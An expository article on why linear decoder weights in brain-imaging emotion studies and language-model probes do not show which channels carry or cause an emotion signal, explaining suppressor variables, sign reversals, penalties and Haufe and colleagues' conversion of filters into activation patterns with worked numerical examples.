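# Why decoder weights do not show which features cause an emotion

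## What do a decoder's weights measure?

A decoder is a statistical model that predicts a label from many measurements. Neuroscientists train decoders on brain scans to predict whether a person was looking at something frightening, or how afraid the person felt. AI researchers train them on the internal numbers of a language model to predict which emotion a text expresses. Most of these decoders are linear, which means they multiply each measurement by a number, called its weight, and add up the results to make a prediction. Because each measurement has one weight, researchers can easily rank the weights or draw them as a picture, and people in both fields have used these to say where an emotion is represented. But training sets the weights only to make predictions accurate, so a measurement that has nothing to do with the emotion can get a large weight.

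Fernandes, Portugal and colleagues (2019) provide a typical case in *How do you perceive threat?*. They scanned 38 students with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The students looked at photographs of a man holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a camera or a household tool. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell from a person's brain images whether the pictures showed guns or harmless objects. When the man pointed the object at the viewer, the classifier was right 79% of the time on people whose scans were not used to train it, and 72% of the time under a second way of splitting the data, compared with 50% for guessing. When he pointed it elsewhere, the classifier did not reliably beat chance.

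For the classifier that worked, Fernandes and colleagues drew the weights on an image of the brain and ranked anatomical regions by their share of the total. Of 120 regions, 60 had some share. Frontal regions together had 39.68%, and visual regions at the back of the brain had 21.18%. The right amygdala, a small structure that textbooks have long linked to fear, had 2.07%, and the left amygdala had 0.68%. The team explicitly based the ranking on the assumption that regions carrying more information about the label will contribute more to the model.

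The accuracy figures are good evidence that the scans contain something that separates guns from cameras, but the ranking is not good evidence of where that signal is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call it a "widespread misconception" that large classifier weights mark brain regions strongly related to the experimental condition. They argue that weights can be small where the signal is present and large where it is absent, even when the classifier is working correctly.

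### A weighted sum of channels

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, 4 mm on each side in the threat study, and records one reading for each. Electroencephalography (EEG) records one reading per electrode on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues call any such measured feature a *channel*. The same electrode at two different moments can count as two channels, and a quantity computed from several sensors can count as one.

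Suppose there are M channels, with readings x₁, x₂, and so on up to x_M. Write x for the whole list. Write s for the signal of interest, which might be +½ when the picture shows a gun and −½ when it shows a camera. A linear decoder produces an estimate of that signal, written ŝ:

ŝ = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

If three voxels read 2, 1 and 4, and their weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.25, the estimate is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. A classifier outputs "gun" or "camera" depending on whether this number is above or below a threshold. A decoder for a graded label, such as a fear rating, uses the number itself as its prediction.

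The list of weights w is the decoder's *filter*, a term from signal processing. Its job is to let the signal through and hold back everything else in the recording. The weight w₁, for example, is the amount by which the estimate changes when the reading in channel 1 rises by one unit *and every other channel stays the same*.

In a brain, one channel seldom changes while the others stay fixed. A heartbeat or a slight head movement changes the signal in many voxels at once, and neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together anyway. Covariance measures how two channels vary together. It is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero when they have no linear relation. The *covariance matrix*, written Σ, lists the covariance of every pair of channels, with each channel's own variance along the diagonal. The weights that predict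 best depend on Σ as well as on how each channel relates to the label. So a voxel's weight can change when a researcher adds other voxels to the decoder or removes them, even though the voxel itself has not changed.

### From the label back to the data

An *encoding model* runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the label and predicts the reading in each channel:

x = a·s + noise

For the first channel this is x₁ = a₁s + noise₁, and the other channels have the same form. The list a is the *activation pattern*. If a₁ is 0.8, the reading in channel 1 is on average 0.8 higher when the signal is one unit higher. If a₁ is zero, the average reading does not change with the signal, and if a₁ is negative, it falls as the signal rises. The noise is everything in the reading that the signal does not account for, including scanner artefacts, heartbeats and all brain activity unrelated to the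 signal.

Many papers call the encoding model a forward model and the decoder a backward model. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (Crosse, Zuk and colleagues, 2021), a methods guide for EEG research, explains that researchers fit a forward model one channel at a time, so they can record from a few well-chosen electrodes and still get sensible values for those. They fit a backward model to all channels jointly, and it generally works better with more of them. The guide describes forward weights as biologically interpretable and says that decoder weights are informative but not interpretable in the same way.

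Although w and a are defined differently, both contain one number per channel, so either can be drawn as a brain map, and readers cannot tell from the map alone which one it shows. Even the sign of a filter weight can mislead, because according to Haufe and colleagues, a positive weight does not indicate that activity in the channel increases with the condition. The fMRI study *Emotion regulation in bipolar disorder type-I* presents its results as a weight map but cautions that a high weight in a voxel does not directly mean greater activity there. *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity* distinguishes asking which voxels contribute to decoding a category from asking which voxels represent it.

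The words "forward" and "backward" can also mislead readers about causes. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* explains that they fit experiments in which a stimulus comes first and brain activity follows. When the decoded quantity is a movement, the brain activity comes first, so the "backward" model runs forward in time. A fear rating is similar, because people give it after the brain response that the scanner recorded. The equation x = a·s + noise describes how the readings vary with the signal, and it holds equally well when the signal did not cause them.

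### What the label stands for

A decoder learns to predict whatever label its makers give it, and studies of emotion use quite different labels. So s is not simply "fear", although we have treated it that way so far.

The threat classifier's *emotion label* was the category of the stimulus. A picture of a gun counted as threatening, however the student viewing it felt. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used self-report instead in *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*. They showed frightening pictures to 67 people, who rated their fear from 1 to 5 after each one, and trained a decoder to predict the ratings. Within a person, predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.89 on average, and at 0.87 in a new group of 20 people.

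These labels are not interchangeable, even though people would call all of them fear in everyday language. Zhou and colleagues tried their decoder on data from conditioning experiments, in which people learn that one cue sometimes comes with an electric shock and another never does. It could not tell the two cues apart better than chance. A decoder that other researchers had built for conditioned threat separated the visual cues with 93% accuracy but did not reliably predict fear ratings. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* compared reported fear with bodily responses and found that the two measures were correlated but their whole-brain decoders were different. The meaning of a map of "fear weights" therefore depends first on which kind of fear the decoder was predicting.

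### The same equations in a language model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Each coordinate of the list can serve as a channel. A *probe* is a decoder, usually linear, that researchers train on activations.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) ran a study similar to Fernandes and colleagues' work on brains, but on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. One of the descriptions for anger was "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball." They averaged the activations over the tokens of each description, which gave 3,072 values per description at each layer. The best probe, at layer 11, classified 63.6%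 of the held-out test descriptions correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

The same algebra applies to language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the probe's weights form a table with one row for each coordinate and one column for each emotion, so every column is a filter in the sense above. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the probe's score as wᵀh, which is w·x with the activations written as h, and apply Haufe's distinction between filter and pattern to it directly. The "noise" here is variation in the activations that comes from everything else about the text, such as its topic, length and style, rather than from a scanner or a heartbeat. Because a coordinate has no anatomical location, researchers tend to treat the whole list w or a as a direction in the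 space of possible activations, whereas neuroscientists would draw a map.

Bollepally and colleagues trained a probe under a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. It kept 60.9% accuracy with 63.4% of its weights at zero, and its filter for "afraid" used 1,318 of the 3,072 coordinates. They conclude that emotion information is spread across many partly redundant coordinates. The count is weak evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. Some of the 1,318 coordinates may carry no fear signal, and some of the other 1,754 may carry a good deal of it but have a weight of zero because another coordinate already supplies the same information.

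In this field, the emotion label usually describes a text. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, and they used the requested emotion as the label. (They use "emotion probe" more loosely than most, for a vector computed by averaging activations, without a classifier.) Recovering such a label does not show whether the model feels anything, and both teams say so about their own results. In the Llama study, a baseline classifier that plainly feels nothing reached 54.6% using only which words occurred in each description, with more weight on rarer ones.

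### Prediction, expression and change

Someone who points at a channel on a weight map and asks whether it "matters" for fear could be asking any of three things:

1. Does this channel help to predict the label?
2. Does this channel express the signal, so that its reading differs when the signal differs?
3. Would the emotion, or the behaviour that goes with it, change if someone altered this channel?

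The filter w describes how one decoder uses a particular set of channels to predict an emotion. How the emotion is expressed in those channels is described by the activation pattern a. Neither shows what would happen if someone intervened. For example, sweaty palms are quite a reliable sign of fear, but drying them does not make anyone less afraid. In the threat study, the right amygdala's 2.07% is its share of one classifier's weighting. This figure does not show whether the amygdala responded more strongly to guns than to cameras, and scans of healthy students cannot establish on their own whether damage to the amygdala would make people feel less threatened.

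Haufe and colleagues imagine two people who use the same recordings. An engineer is building a brain-computer interface, a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals. The engineer needs accurate estimates of the patient's mental state, and should keep a channel dominated by heartbeat signals if it improves them. A surgeon has to decide where to cut without destroying a mental function. A surgeon who relied on classifier weights could both remove tissue that has no part in the function and overlook tissue that does.

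The contrast shows why accurate decoding does not justify reading a decoder's weights as a map of the brain. It is less helpful for distinguishing regions that express a signal from regions where an intervention would change it. Haufe and colleagues recommend that the surgeon use activation patterns instead of filters. This is an improvement, but cutting is an intervention, so the surgeon needs to know what the patient will lose. Activation patterns don't show this, because a region can express a signal that it only receives from elsewhere.

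In language models, the gap between filter and pattern is easy to measure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two for 150 probes, none of them about emotion, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The median was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Researchers can also test directly whether a vector changes what a model writes by adding it to the activations while the model runs, a technique called *steering*. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), an accurate emotion probe shows that the information is present, but it is an open empirical question whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction will shift the emotion of the text. For truthfulness and for positive versus negative sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that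 the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that changed the output most in any of the three models they studied.

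## Why can a channel that carries no emotion signal get a large weight?

A channel that records only noise can still improve a decoder, because the decoder can use it to cancel the same noise in other channels. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with two channels. Channel 1 records the signal plus a disturbance, and channel 2 records the disturbance alone:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

They suggest a heartbeat as the disturbance, but fear can change the heartbeat, so a slow drift in the scanner is a cleaner example for an emotion decoder. As before, s is +½ for a gun and −½ for a camera. On one trial the picture shows a gun and the drift is −2, so channel 1 reads −1.5 and channel 2 reads −2. On another it shows a camera and the drift is 3, so they read 2.5 and 3. Judging by the sign of channel 1 alone would give the wrong answer on both trials, because the drift is much larger than the signal. Subtracting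 channel 2 from channel 1 gives the correct values, +½ and −½, and would do so on every other trial too.

The best decoder is therefore ŝ = x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1. On a map of weight sizes, the two channels look equally important, yet channel 2 on its own predicts the picture no better than chance. It is useful only in combination with channel 1. For example, if channel 1 reads 2.5 and the drift is 3, the signal must be −½. According to Haufe and colleagues, two non-zero weights show only that the signal is present in at least one of the channels.

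Channel 2 is a *suppressor channel*, meaning that it is unrelated to the label but helps the decoder by cancelling noise in other channels. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) recounts that P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable can have no correlation with an outcome and still improve its prediction, because it correlates with the other predictors. Horst named such variables suppressors. Suppose an employer uses a written test to predict how well people will repair engines, and the scores depend partly on reading ability, which doesn't affect the repairs. If a poor reader and a good reader get the same score, the poor reader is probably the better mechanic. The best prediction formula therefore gives reading ability a negative weight, even though poor readers are, on average, no better at repairing engines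 than anyone else.

A period of time can also act as a suppressor. If the experimenter chooses pictures at random, brain activity recorded before a picture appears cannot contain information about it. But the change in activity from before the picture to after it may be very informative, so a decoder may give large weights to both periods. Haufe and colleagues warn that a reader of those weights could wrongly conclude that the brain distinguished the pictures before they appeared.

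A suppressor's weight has no upper limit. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) generalises the example by letting each channel record the disturbance at a different strength. If channel 2 picks up the drift only a tenth as strongly as channel 1, the decoder has to give channel 2 ten times the weight of channel 1 to cancel the drift, even though only channel 1 carries the emotion signal.

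### How the best weights follow from the noise

In real recordings, two channels seldom contain exactly the same disturbance. Haufe and colleagues therefore give another example in which the noise in the two channels overlaps only partly. The average reading in channel 1 is 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. In channel 2 the average is zero in both. Write Δμ for the list of differences between the averages:

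Δμ = (3, 0)

Within each condition, the noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, and the covariance between them is −0.30. Written as a matrix, with rows separated by a semicolon:

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The decoder's average score, w·x, differs between the two conditions by w·Δμ, and the variance of the scores within a condition is wᵀΣw. A common measure of how well the scores separate the conditions is d′, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

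d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

The best weights make d′ as large as possible. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves d′ unchanged, so we can hold the top of the fraction fixed and look for the weights that make the noise smallest. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the condition that Σw must be proportional to Δμ. Solving for w gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A standard classifier called linear discriminant analysis uses this rule. When the noise follows a normal distribution with the same covariance in both conditions, and both are equally common, no other classifier makes fewer errors.

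The condition also explains why suppressors get any weight. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between the noise in one channel and the noise in the decoder's score. For a channel with no mean difference, that covariance must be zero. Otherwise, adding or subtracting a little more of the channel would cancel some noise without losing any signal.

With Haufe and colleagues' numbers, the determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, and the calculation is:

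Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/0.063) × (0.45, 0.90) ∝ (1, 2)

Channel 2, which carries no signal, gets twice the weight of channel 1, and this time the weight is positive. When the noise in channel 2 is one unit high, the noise in channel 1 is on average two units low (−0.30/0.15 = −2), so the decoder adds twice channel 2 to make up for it.

The score x₁ + 2x₂ has the same mean difference as channel 1 alone, 3, but its noise variance is 0.42 instead of 1.02. This raises d′ from 2.97 to 4.63. With normal noise and a threshold halfway between the means, the score is about 99% accurate, and removing channel 2 because it carries no signal would lower accuracy to about 93%.

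Some of that factor of two is due to units. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) solves the two-channel problem in general and finds that the suppressor's weight divided by the other channel's is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two channels and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. Here c is −0.77, and the noise in channel 2 is much smaller than in channel 1. Rescaling the channels so that their noise was equally large would change the ratio from 2 to 0.77.

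Rescaling guarantees that a suppressor has a smaller weight than a signal channel only when there are just two channels. Suppose that ten voxels each record the signal, the same drift and some independent noise, and an eleventh records only the drift. The best decoder averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh, so each signal voxel gets a weight of 0.1 and the drift voxel gets −1. If the drift and the independent noise are equally strong, the drift voxel still has about seven times the weight of any other voxel after rescaling.

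### Zero weights and reversed signs

Decoders can also give no weight to a channel that does carry the signal. Suppose channel 2 is a noisier copy of channel 1:

x₂ = x₁ + independent noise

A channel that carries emotion signal can also get zero weight. This might happen if one brain region passes its activity on to another, so that channel 2 records the same signal and noise as channel 1, plus some added noise. If the mean difference is 3 in both channels, and the original noise and the added noise each have a variance of 1, a decoder that used channel 2 alone would be right about 86% of the time. But channel 2 adds only noise to a decoder that already has channel 1, so the best weights are proportional to (1, 0), and a weight map would leave the second region blank.

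A weight can even have the wrong sign. Let both channels have a noise variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.8, and let the mean differences be 1 and 0.5, so that both channels rise with the emotion. Then

w ∝ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5, 0.5 − 0.8 × 1) = (0.6, −0.3)

Channel 2 contains half as much signal as channel 1 but much of the same noise. Subtracting half of channel 2 from channel 1 removes a quarter of the mean difference but reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a third. This raises the decoder's accuracy from 69% to about 71%. Channel 2 now has a negative weight, and a reader who took that sign literally would think that its activity falls with the emotion.

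All these cases follow from one formula. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give it for an ordinary regression with two predictors on standard scales. If r₁ and r₂ are the channels' correlations with the label and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, the weight of channel 2 is

(r₂ − r₁·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The product r₁·r₁₂ is the correlation channel 2 would have with the label from its overlap with channel 1 alone. Channel 2's weight is positive if its actual correlation with the label is higher than this product and negative if it is lower. In every row of the table, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.44 with the label and 0.60 with channel 2. All the rows come from Nickerson and Brown except the one with a zero weight, which follows from their formula.

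| Correlation of channel 2 with the label | Weight of channel 1 | Weight of channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.264 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 |

As channel 2's correlation with the label (left-hand column) falls from 0.264 to zero, its weight grows in size. In the top row, both weights keep the right sign but shrink, which Nickerson and Brown describe as the most common situation in regression.

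Signs can also reverse when channels are not nearly identical. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) discusses a reversed sign for a pair of predictors with a variance inflation factor of only 1.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Researchers routinely use this factor to detect overlapping predictors, but it depends only on the correlations between predictors, so it cannot show which analyses have a reversed sign.

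### Why penalties on the weights do not help

A brain scan usually has far more voxels than an experiment has trials, so a decoder could fit chance patterns in the data. To prevent this, researchers add a penalty for large weights (regularisation). A ridge penalty shrinks all the weights, while a lasso penalty sets many of them to zero. The lasso map then has only a few bright spots, and it looks as if it shows where the signal is.

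A penalty that favors sparse filters may not show which channels carry the signal. Neuroscientists may have good reasons to think that an emotion involves few brain regions, but that is a belief about the activation pattern a, and the penalty acts on the filter w. Haufe and colleagues point out that a sparse filter can extract a signal that many channels express, and that a filter with many non-zero weights can extract a signal that only one channel expresses. The examples above show both cases. With the noisy copy, the signal is in two channels and the best filter needs only one, while with the scanner drift, the signal is in one channel and the best filter needs two.

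A ridge penalty of strength λ changes the rule for the best weights to w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. This adds λ to each variance and leaves the covariances unchanged. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to channel 1's becomes 0.30/(0.15 + λ). A penalty of 0.15 makes the weights equal, and the decoder is then about 98% accurate. A penalty of 1.35 reduces the suppressor's weight to a fifth of channel 1's, but accuracy falls to about 94%, barely better than using channel 1 alone. A strong penalty therefore makes this map less misleading, but researchers usually choose the penalty that predicts best on held-out data, which favours keeping a useful suppressor.

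Penalties can also change what a map appears to show about a channel. In the reversed-sign example, the same data give channel 2 a negative weight when λ is below 0.6, a weight of zero at 0.6 and a positive weight above it.

Penalties often help a decoder to estimate the signal, and Haufe and colleagues object only to reading the penalised weights as a map. In their simulation with 64 channels, penalised filters still had large weights where there was no signal. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a sparse model leaves researchers with fewer features to investigate, but it does not guarantee that those features are related to the label.

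Correlated channels cause the problem, so one possible fix is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this, most of which mix the original channels into new, uncorrelated ones. On small artificial images, three of the methods made importance maps nearly as accurate as those for images with uncorrelated backgrounds. But in the two-channel problem, the suppressor kept a non-zero weight under four of the five methods.

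The exception was partial regression, which replaces each channel with the part of it that the other channels cannot predict. Applied to the example with weights of 1 and 2, it turns channel 1 into x₁ + 2x₂, which is the best decoder again. The suppressor's weight is zero only because the new channel 1 already includes its contribution. Clark and colleagues add that even this result does not carry over to larger numbers of channels.

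### How often do misleading weights occur?

Two-channel examples prove that misleading weights are possible, but not that they are common. Haufe and colleagues chose their covariance matrix to produce the weights they wanted. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that such examples are special cases in which the signal is weak compared with the noise. They set out to measure what happens when the signal is stronger.

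Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda added an artificial signal to real brain noise, so they knew exactly which channels contained the signal. The noise came from a patient with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in the brain and rested for five minutes with eyes closed. After quality checks, 38 electrodes remained. The researchers divided the recording into trials of an imaginary experiment, 60 in condition A and 56 in condition B, and added a smooth one-second bump to the A trials. They varied the number of channels with the bump from 2 to all 38, and the strength of the bump from 1 to 8 times the variability of the channel's average recording in condition B.

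They trained two linear classifiers on every combination. One was a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two groups of trials, and the other was a sparse method that groups the data by channel. They then ranked the channels by contribution and counted how many channels with no added signal came near the top.

Both classifiers produced such false positives when the signal was weak, though the sparse method produced fewer. Neither produced any when the signal was strong. In most conditions, a channel without signal was unlikely to reach the top ten. For the support vector machine, the similarity between the channel weights and the true signal averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Testing each channel separately, by contrast, gave some false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal.

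This is good evidence against dismissing every weight map. If the signal is strong and present in many channels, most of the top-ranked channels will probably carry it. The evidence supports any particular map of an emotion less strongly.

In theory, signal strength matters less than the simulation suggests. Under the rule w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, multiplying the mean difference by ten does not change the ratio between the weights, so the suppressor in Haufe and colleagues' example would still get twice the weight of the signal channel. The false positives probably disappeared because, in a support vector machine, cancelling noise does little to widen the gap between the two groups of trials once a strong signal has pulled them far apart.

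In the simulation, the support vector machine classified every trial correctly in 38% of the combinations, and the sparse method did so in half of them. Decoding emotion is rarely that easy. The threat classifier of Fernandes and colleagues, for example, was 79% accurate. That puts the study closer to the conditions in which Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda found false positives, but it does not prove that the classifier's map contains any.

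The simulation also used noise from a single patient, and correlations in that noise create suppressors. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that they did not vary how the noise correlates between channels, and they expect fMRI data to be smoother across space than their recordings. Their rankings also don't show whether a weight's sign is reversed. For the support vector machine, they averaged the absolute values of the weights, so a signal channel with a large weight of the wrong sign would count as a success.

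Researchers with real data do not know how strong the signal is or how many channels carry it. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say this is not straightforward to find out and suggest combining several measures, including separate tests of each channel and the accuracy of both sparse and non-sparse decoders.

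## How are decoder weights converted into activation patterns?

A researcher who has trained a linear decoder does not have to guess whether its weight map is misleading. Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts the filter into an activation pattern, using only the weights and the recordings. For a decoder with one output, ŝ = w·x, the formula is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the readings across all trials, and Var(ŝ) is the variance of the decoder's output. Multiplying the weights by Σₓ makes the correction. Dividing by Var(ŝ) rescales the map without changing its shape.

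### Where the formula comes from

The derivation starts from the encoding model, with the decoder's output ŝ in place of the true signal s:

x = a·ŝ + ε

We assume that every channel has an average of zero, which researchers can arrange by subtracting the averages. The equation alone does not determine a, because for any choice of a, some leftover noise ε satisfies it. Haufe and colleagues therefore require ε to be uncorrelated with the output ŝ. If the two were correlated, a would have missed something that the output could account for.

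To find a, multiply both sides by ŝ and average over all trials, writing E[…] for the average:

E[xŝ] = a·E[ŝ²] + E[εŝ]

The last term is zero because of the requirement. The left-hand side is the covariance of each channel with the output, and E[ŝ²] is the variance of the output, so

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

Since ŝ is a weighted sum of the channels, Cov(x, ŝ) equals Σₓw, which gives the formula. Each entry of a is the slope of the line that best predicts one channel's reading from the decoder's output. A researcher can find out which channels express the output by checking which ones vary with it.

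Some decoders have several outputs, such as one score for each of ten emotions. Write W for the table of filters, with one column per output, A for the matching table of patterns, and Σŝ for the covariance matrix of the outputs. The same steps then give the general theorem:

A = ΣₓWΣŝ⁻¹

The inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix exists as long as no output is a weighted sum of the others. When the outputs are correlated, it adjusts each output's pattern for the other outputs as well as changing the scale. Suppose that a fear score and an anger score each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that a channel has a covariance of 0.5 with the fear score and 0.6 with the anger score. A pattern computed for the fear score alone gives the channel a value of 0.5. In the joint pattern, its value for fear is only 0.06, because the value now describes how the channel changes with the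 fear score while the anger score stays the same. Anyone reading a map from a decoder of several emotions therefore needs to know whether the patterns were computed separately or jointly.

### The formula applied to the suppressor

In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 2, only channel 1 carried the signal. The covariance matrix there described the noise within each condition. Across all trials, channel 1 also varies because its average differs by 3 between the conditions. If both conditions are equally common, this adds 3²/4 = 2.25 to its variance:

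Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

Σₓw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

Var(ŝ) = 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67

a = (1, 0)

The pattern value of channel 2 is zero because the decoder has removed the shared noise from its output, so the output no longer varies with channel 2.

The formula also corrects the other errors. The noisy copy, which had a weight of zero, gets the same pattern value as the original channel. In the example with a reversed sign, the weights of 0.6 and −0.3 become a pattern proportional to (1, 0.5), which matches the true differences between the conditions.

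The conversion does not change the shape of a map if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues note that the channels in real brain recordings are almost always correlated.

### What the decoder adds

In all these examples, the pattern was proportional to the mean differences Δμ. This always happens with linear discriminant analysis, because its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ and multiplying them by Σ gives Δμ back. Using Σₓ instead of Σ changes only the pattern's scale, because the extra variance also comes from Δμ.

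Researchers can also predict a graded label y, such as a fear rating, by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared prediction errors. The weights are then Σₓ⁻¹Cov(x, y), and the conversion turns them into a pattern proportional to Cov(x, y), the covariance of each channel with the label.

A researcher could have computed either map without training a decoder. For the threat study, this would mean taking the difference between the average scan for guns and the average scan for harmless objects. Haufe and colleagues state that such a decoder improves the estimate of the label but makes the results no more interpretable than a separate analysis of each channel. The two methods are only approximately equivalent for decoders that use penalties or other measures of error. Researchers also can't use the simpler method when there is no label, as when they separate an EEG recording into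 underlying rhythms.

A decoder provides a prediction for each new trial or person, and it can detect a signal too weak to find in any one channel. For example, Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, used scans of healthy young adults at rest to predict scores on tests of intelligence and general cognition. Their channels were 70,500 connections, each measuring how closely the activity of two brain regions rose and fell together. They tested every connection separately in groups of 200 people and corrected for the number of tests. For each score, at least 82% of the groups had no significant connection. Yet ridge decoders trained on groups of the same size predicted other people's scores with average correlations of 0.19 to 0.32.

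These modest correlations are evidence of a signal that the separate tests usually missed, but they do not show which connections carry it.

### Tests on simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on artificial data for which they knew the true pattern. They arranged 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left corner and, with the opposite sign, in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the label overlapped with the signal in the upper left and also appeared in the upper right. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, with a different noise covariance for each dataset.

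They trained three versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and measured how closely each map correlated with the true pattern. The filter's correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. After conversion, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99, even though the filters had looked very different.

The filters gave large weights to channels in the upper right corner that contained no signal, and these weights were very stable across datasets. Haufe and colleagues point out that a statistical test would have found them significantly different from zero. A channel can therefore have a significant weight and still be a suppressor.

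Each channel's covariance with the label, which requires no decoder, did as well as the converted filters. Each channel's *correlation* with the label scored only 0.87. Correlation divides by the channel's total variability, and the distractor made the upper left corner highly variable. The correlation there dropped sharply, although the signal was as strong as in the lower left.

These results are convincing as a check of the algebra, but they are less informative about how well the conversion works on a typical brain scan. This is because the artificial data followed the linear model exactly and had about 16 samples per channel, whereas an fMRI study of emotion usually has far more voxels than trials.

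For a test on real data, Haufe and colleagues used a five-minute EEG recording of a man resting with his eyes closed in a parked car. They extracted five rhythms in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second). Nobody knew the true patterns, but electrical activity from a small source spreads through the head and produces a smooth map on the scalp, so the researchers could check how well a single source would explain each map.

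For each activation pattern, the best single source produced a scalp map that correlated with the pattern at 0.96 to 0.98. These sources were near the motor areas and in the visual areas at the back of the head, where earlier research had found alpha rhythms. For the filters, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56. Every filter had its largest weights over the centre of the head, even for rhythms that came from the back.

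The EEG result shows that the patterns are physically plausible and the filters are not. It is less direct evidence for fMRI, where signals do not spread across the scalp in this way. Haufe and colleagues also converted filters for fMRI recordings from the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque. The patterns were smoother than the filters and followed the layers of the cortex, but the team judged the maps against known anatomy and physiology, without a numerical score.

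### When the pattern is wrong or incomplete

The formula describes the decoder's output ŝ, not the true signal s. Any noise the decoder fails to remove is part of ŝ, so channels that record this noise will also appear in the pattern.

Suppose a poor decoder in the two-channel example uses only channel 1, with weights of (1, 0). Its pattern is (1, −0.09), so channel 2 now seems to express the signal. The −0.09 looks small only because channel 2's readings are small. Channel 2's correlation with the decoder's output is −0.43, but all of it comes from noise that the two channels share.

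A strong penalty can have the same effect. The ridge penalty of 1.35 made the weight map less misleading, but it also left shared noise in the output. The correlation between channel 2 and the output went from zero to −0.39, so the pattern became worse. According to Haufe and colleagues, as the penalty grows, the pattern approaches the mean differences "smoothed" by the covariance of the data, so each channel's value also includes differences from the channels it varies with.

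Haufe and colleagues advise considering a pattern only together with the output it describes, and suggest that accuracy on new data can indicate whether the pattern is worth interpreting. Researchers who have the labels can also compute each channel's covariance with the label directly. In the example, this covariance is zero for channel 2 whatever the penalty, although in a small sample it would differ somewhat from zero by chance.

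The activation pattern from even a perfect decoder cannot separate correlated brain processes. If frightening pictures make people both afraid and more attentive, a pattern for fear will include channels that reflect only attention. A faster heartbeat could also add voxels near large blood vessels. These channels belong in the pattern because they vary with the label. Data analysis also cannot show whether two processes occur together because of how the brain works or because of how the experiment was designed.

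A large artefact can dominate a covariance map even if it is only slightly related to the label. Haufe and colleagues say that a correlation map may be more useful in this case, despite its lower score in their simulation, because it gives higher values to channels that are closely related to the label.

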